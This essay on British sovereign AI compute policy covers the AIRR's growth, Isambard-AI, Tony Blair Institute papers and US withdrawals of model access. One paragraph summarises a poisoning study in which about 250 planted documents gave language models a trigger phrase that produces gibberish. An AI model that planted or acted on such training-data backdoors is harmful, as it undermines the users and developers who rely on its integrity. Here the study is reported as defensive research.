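The criticism that British plans came too late is well supported. The joint report called for exascale capacity by the middle of 2024, and Britain still has no public machine of that size. The one-year deadline explains some of the gap, and the cancellation explains much of the rest. Isambard-AI took about 20 months from its funding announcement to its full opening, close to the 18 months estimated for a very large computer in the Future of Compute Review. Only renting could have met the deadline, and the government didn't plan to rent on any scale until 2025.

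The funding is harder to fault, because the sums promised since 2025 exceed the £1.3 billion withdrawn in 2024, even excluding the mixed-chip machine. They also exceed the likely cost of 30,000 accelerators in 2023, but they will buy a smaller share of the world's compute than those accelerators would have provided then.

### Growth compared with the rest of the world

Twentyfold growth in five years means that the AIRR's capacity will double about every 14 months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That estimate covers new sales rather than total capacity, but if sales kept growing at that rate, the total in use would eventually grow about as fast. Doubling every nine months means growing roughly a hundredfold in five years, so the AIRR could hit its target and still end up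 with a fifth of its present share of world capacity. The trend may not last, since sales growth has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold.

The AIRR will fall much further behind the largest training runs. DSIT expected demand for frontier compute to rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If that rise is counted from 2025, a twentyfold expansion of the AIRR would still leave it 500 times smaller relative to the frontier than it was at the start.

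Isambard-AI runs on about 5 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in the United States, the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, had 946 megawatts for its computers, about 190 times as much. Electricity is a rough guide to computing power, because newer chips do more with each watt. The gap is wider when measured in chips, as Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million H100s for the largest known data centre is about 275 times Isambard-AI's total. The AIRR's 2030 target is about 7 per cent of that 1.5 million.

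Ministers respond to such comparisons by saying that the state was never going to supply most of Britain's compute. DSIT wrote that public machines would make up "only a small share" of national capacity and left the rest to private investors. The department's main tool is the AI Growth Zone, an area where the government helps developers of very large data centres get land and power. It forecast that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times the existing capacity, and wanted at least one zone to exceed a gigawatt. By June 2026, according to DSIT, investors had committed £28 billion to the zones. A gigawatt site would be comparable to Colossus 2 but would come four years later, and its owners would decide who used it unless the government had negotiated a share.

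### Other critics, and what Phillips has said

After the 2024 cancellation, techUK told the government to produce new proposals quickly or lose out to other countries, TechRadar reported. A comment article in Times Higher Education was titled *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*. When the Tony Blair Institute, the think tank behind the joint report, returned to the subject in July 2025, it was less concerned with training models than with having enough data centres to use AI across the economy. Its *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* warned that "it will be too late" if Britain waits until demand is high.

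Womersley was angry about the cancellation, which he compared to Rishi Sunak's decision to abandon the northern leg of HS2, but he also warned against putting too much of the budget into the largest machines. For every problem that needs an exascale computer, he told Times Higher Education, there are ten that need a tenth of its capability and a hundred that need a hundredth. If he is right, a government could meet the joint report's demand for exascale computing and still serve most researchers badly.

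A search found no interview, article or post in which Phillips comments on the AIRR's £300 million, the Edinburgh cancellation or revival, the Compute Roadmap or the Hardware Plan. In his *Spectator* article, published a few days before the AIRR announcement, he credited the government with "a decent job of being ahead of the curve" for hosting the summit and didn't mention British public compute. The subject also didn't come up when Statecraft interviewed him after the 2024 election, possibly before the Edinburgh decision.

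Phillips told Statecraft in that interview that both main parties were wrong to leave bold commitments on science and technology out of their 2024 manifestos. He was speaking generally, but the remark bears on what happened at Edinburgh. The Conservatives' 2019 promise of ARIA had given his team a ready answer to officials who objected that the agency was risky, but Labour had made no such promise about the Edinburgh computer.

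## Does the state need to own frontier-scale compute?

The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026) argued that Britain couldn't match the scale and capital of the United States or China, and didn't have to. This was a change of emphasis for the institute, which had published the call for 30,000 accelerators but no longer treated a place near the frontier as something Britain needed to buy. The institute still supported the AIRR and didn't retract its 2023 proposals, which were for a research cluster and a laboratory to examine frontier models, not for a British rival to ChatGPT.

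### Access before ownership

The Tony Blair Institute had set out the reasoning two months earlier in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026). According to the paper, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. A country that wants more independence has to spend more on its own machines. If it relies on foreign platforms, it gets better AI for its money but less control. The institute thinks most countries should accept that bargain and improve its terms by keeping several suppliers and becoming hard to replace in some part of the industry. Blair wrote in the foreword that the instinct to do everything at home was understandable but wrong. None of the 2023 report's four authors is among the paper's listed contributors.

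Beyond cost, the institute argues that going without the best systems is itself a loss of sovereignty. A health service or an army that uses a worse model because it is British may end up weaker than one that uses a better American model on negotiated terms.

The institute proposed that Britain set up a national laboratory for open-source AI. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the finished network, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The laboratory would adapt these models for health care and science, build shared tools for government departments, and maintain software that everyone depends on. It would grow out of i.AI, the government's in-house AI team, and have a small core of technical staff and visiting fellows.

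The quality of open models supports the plan. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These results cover only cybersecurity. Both models also come from Chinese companies, so a British strategy built on them would rely on foreign firms continuing to publish. If they stopped, Britain could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but these would soon be out of date.

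Phillips doesn't appear to have answered the institute's newer papers. His 2023 premises suggest he would reply that the papers deal mainly with using AI, while he was worried about who understands and controls it. A department can be very good at adapting open models without knowing what the next closed model will be able to do.

### Many smaller machines

Computational scientists have a different objection, which would apply even if money were no problem. John Womersley estimated that for every exascale problem there are ten a tenth the size and a hundred a hundredth the size. If so, each of the three groups needs the same total amount of computing, and a peak machine that ran only the largest jobs would meet a third of the demand and serve fewer than one project in a hundred.

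A large computer can also run many small jobs side by side, but this is expensive because part of the price is for a very fast network between processors, which small jobs hardly use. Several medium-sized machines also spread the risk. When ministers cancelled the Edinburgh computer in 2024, they removed all the planned exascale capacity with one decision.

Reserving accelerators for AI adds to the waste. Isambard-AI's chips can also run simulations, roughly ten times as fast as ARCHER2. If only AI projects may use them, an engineer whose code already runs on GPUs has to queue for a much slower machine, even when some accelerators are idle.

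This is a convincing account of how to get the most science from a budget, but it weakens the 2023 proposals less than it seems to, because their main purpose was to let the state study frontier AI, and a large training run can't easily be split between distant medium-sized machines. The scientists' argument does suggest a cheap improvement, which is to open the AIRR's idle hours to simulation while still guaranteeing AI researchers large blocks of time.

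### Adoption first

Another view is that Britain's shortage of compute matters less than its difficulty in using AI. A compute cluster doesn't help a hospital whose records are in incompatible systems and whose staff have no time to learn new tools. The Tony Blair Institute expects many countries to gain far more from spreading AI through the economy than from training the most advanced models, and it lists skilled people, capable officials and energy supply among the conditions for doing so.

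The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, started out more sceptical but reached a similar conclusion about Britain. It found that the government was funding infrastructure and research without tying the funding to commitments from public bodies to use the results. It wanted the state to become an anchor customer for British AI, meaning a large early buyer whose orders let a company grow. Britain had about £2 billion to invest, which was modest by international standards, so it had to be selective.

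The government already directs part of its effort to companies. In a letter to another peer, the minister Leong (2025) described the £500 million Sovereign AI Unit as a way to turn promising start-ups into "national AI champions". Labour withdrew the same amount from the AIRR in 2024.

But the Bennett School's findings also count against relying on access. It thought Britain's deals with large technology companies let the country use their products without learning to build anything, and warned of "managed dependence". Successful adoption could make this worse, since an interruption would do more harm once hospitals and tax offices rely on a foreign model. Someone who shares Phillips's premises would therefore want adoption and public expertise to grow together. The government would still have to choose between them when setting its budget, and on economic growth alone the case for adoption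 is stronger.

### Enough compute to keep services running

On a more limited idea of sovereignty, Britain needs enough domestic compute to keep hospitals, the security services and core administration working if a foreign supplier failed or a foreign government cut off access. That requires machines in Britain that can run a trained model, but not a cluster that can train a new one. The Tony Blair Institute accepts the need for such a baseline but considers frontier-scale capacity "neither feasible nor necessary for most countries".

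A rough calculation shows how much more compute it takes to train a frontier model than to run a large model for the civil service. Suppose a large open-weight model uses 50 billion of its parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to produce each token, a word or piece of a word. At two operations per parameter, a token takes about 10^11 operations. Isambard-AI, working at a tenth of its theoretical 16-bit speed, could produce over five million tokens a second, or nearly a million a day for each of Britain's roughly half a million civil servants. Training a model like Grok 4 on the same machine would take nearly nine years.

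A million tokens is plenty for drafting letters and answering questions. AI agents working on long tasks can use many times more, so a government that handed whole processes to agents would need a bigger reserve. Isambard-AI's users would also have to give up their machine in an emergency. Still, a state could buy enough inference capacity for essential services without trying to match frontier-scale compute. This is probably the easiest form of sovereign compute to justify, but Phillips and his co-authors didn't estimate how much Britain needed.

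### Can expertise stand in for compute?

The AI Security Institute is the best available test of whether a state can influence AI companies without a frontier cluster. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and attracting excellent technical staff despite paying less than companies do. Safety institutes elsewhere, including in the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. All this required skilled people and access to other organisations' models, but Britain did not need to train a frontier model.

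Some questions do call for training models. For example, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025), a study by the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, used Isambard-AI. Poisoning means planting documents in a model's training data to make it misbehave later. The researchers tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish, so that the models would produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had over 20 times as much training data as the smallest.

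The researchers couldn't have run this experiment through an API, because they had to control what went into the models, but they didn't need a giant cluster either. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest model took about 2×10^22 operations to train, a thousandth of the figure for GPT-4. The whole of Isambard-AI, running at a third of its theoretical speed, could do that in about three hours.

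The study also did not establish whether the pattern continues in much larger models, and Phillips's side could fairly raise this point. Isambard-AI would need more than four months to train a single model of GPT-4's size, and the original experiment required dozens of models. A public laboratory with ten times the compute could investigate dangers that appear only at scale, and could choose its questions without having to find a willing company to work with. This case is reconstructed from the 2023 argument, but it is the strongest reason to want more compute than the AIRR now has.

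The institute's access to finished models is much less secure than its expertise. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". Washington later dropped the request, according to a Telegraph article cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

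The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and giving it one would take legislation. The episode supports what Phillips wrote in 2023 about relying on companies' goodwill, although this time the companies' own government had intervened. The episode does little to strengthen the case for public compute. Even with 100,000 accelerators of its own, the institute couldn't have tested Claude Opus 5.5, because Anthropic had the only copies.

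The institute was invited because of its expertise, and moderate compute let it do original research, but neither gave it a right to see the next model. A law that made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain might give it that right, although an American company under conflicting orders could release the model in Britain later or not at all. The 2023 report predicted that international law would eventually require disclosure, but that part of its plan has progressed much less than the part about computers.

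### The June 2026 withdrawal

A more serious interruption had come that summer, when the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's account of both events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare treated the result as a licensing system in practice.

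A foreign government can cut off access, and an allied one has done so. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, concluded that Britain couldn't rely on allies and had to fix start-up funding and build more of the technology itself. A House of Commons committee warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies" (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*). The Oxford researchers added that overseas companies own or control much of Britain's computing capacity, so a data centre in Britain may be no safer than one abroad.

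It is less clear what a large British cluster would have changed during those 19 days. Users who had lost one of Anthropic's models needed another model, which hardware alone would not have provided. Britain could have run an open-weight model on its own machines. Judging by the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity results, this would have set users back several months in model capability. That would be tolerable for most public services, and it would require only the kind of inference capacity that Isambard-AI already has, not a frontier cluster.

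Britain might not have had a rival model ready even if ministers had done what the 2023 report asked and fully funded Sentinel. Thirty thousand chips of Isambard-AI's generation, running at a third of their theoretical speed, would take about 19 months to train a model like Grok 4, which was already a year old by the summer of 2026. To keep up, a cluster would have had to quadruple in capacity every year. Sentinel also wasn't meant to advance the frontier without improvements in safety.

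Phillips's premises still support a reply, though this too is a reconstruction. Nineteen days is a mild test compared with a long cut-off during a crisis. By then it would be too late to recruit a team that knew how to train large models, or to build somewhere for it to work. On this view, public compute is partly a way to keep such a team in practice. That is reasonable insurance, but it justifies much less hardware than the state would need to match the leading companies.

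*Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper on the website of the Portulans Institute, a research organisation, offers a compromise along these lines. It argues that rules without compute to back them are vulnerable to this kind of withdrawal, and that states outside the United States and China should pool enough capacity to make dependence reversible. Pooling would lower the cost for each country, but it would require partners who keep sharing in an emergency. British researchers have already been outside one such arrangement, the European exascale project.

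### British clusters, American chips

Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips and Dawn on Intel's, so both of the AIRR's first clusters depend on American companies. Those companies depend in turn on Taiwan, which manufactures nearly all advanced AI chips, and on the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. China has tried harder than any other country to escape its dependence on this supply chain, and Britain has no realistic prospect of doing better alone. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that China has pursued technological self-sufficiency since 2006 and invested enormously, yet its firms are still several generations behind in the printing process.

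Whether the British clusters count as sovereign depends on how far ahead one looks. The British operator of a Bristol data centre decides what its chips run, and an American export ban wouldn't immediately stop them working. Repairs and software updates would become difficult first, but the larger problem would be replacing the chips. A three-year ban, like a three-year delay in opening, would reduce a cluster's compute relative to the frontier to a sixty-fourth of what it had been, even if every chip still worked. Ownership therefore gives the UK a few years of independence, whereas a rented American cloud service might stop within hours.

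American chips are sufficient for the inference reserve, for which a few years is a long time. Keeping Britain near the frontier, as Phillips and his co-authors wanted, requires continuous imports, and the policy they favoured would increase them. The best answer from their premises, though Phillips does not seem to have given it, is that depending on a chip supplier is less dangerous than depending on a model supplier. Chips arrive before they are needed and last for years, while a company or its government can withdraw a hosted model at any moment.

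Ministers hope British chips will reduce the exposure. The UK Government (2025) offered up to £100 million as a "first customer" for British AI chips in public supercomputers. By June 2026 the commitment was £150 million, enough for about 4,000 chips at Isambard-AI's cost per chip. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry* had described a once-in-20-years chance to build a profitable industry, and recommended training more designers and improving their access to finance. British-designed chips would probably still be made in Taiwan. Their value would lie in bargaining power, because it is harder to cut off a country that supplies something others need.

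The council's broader advice on AI sovereignty, given to ministers in July 2026 and published on 19 October, is closer to the Tony Blair Institute's current position than to the 2023 report. *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (Mercer, 2026) reports that the council defines sovereignty as enough influence over AI to meet national goals, capture the benefits and withstand pressure. The council wants Britain to develop selected capabilities at home and keep trusted access to the leading foreign models. It advises ministers to first map the country's AI infrastructure and decide "where dependence is acceptable" (quoted in Koopman), and says one official should coordinate the investment.

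The council did suggest setting aside national supercomputing time to try out British models in health care and national security. It also asked ministers to consider an open-source British model proposed by the Alan Turing Institute, whose AI work Phillips and his co-authors had wanted to wind down in 2023.
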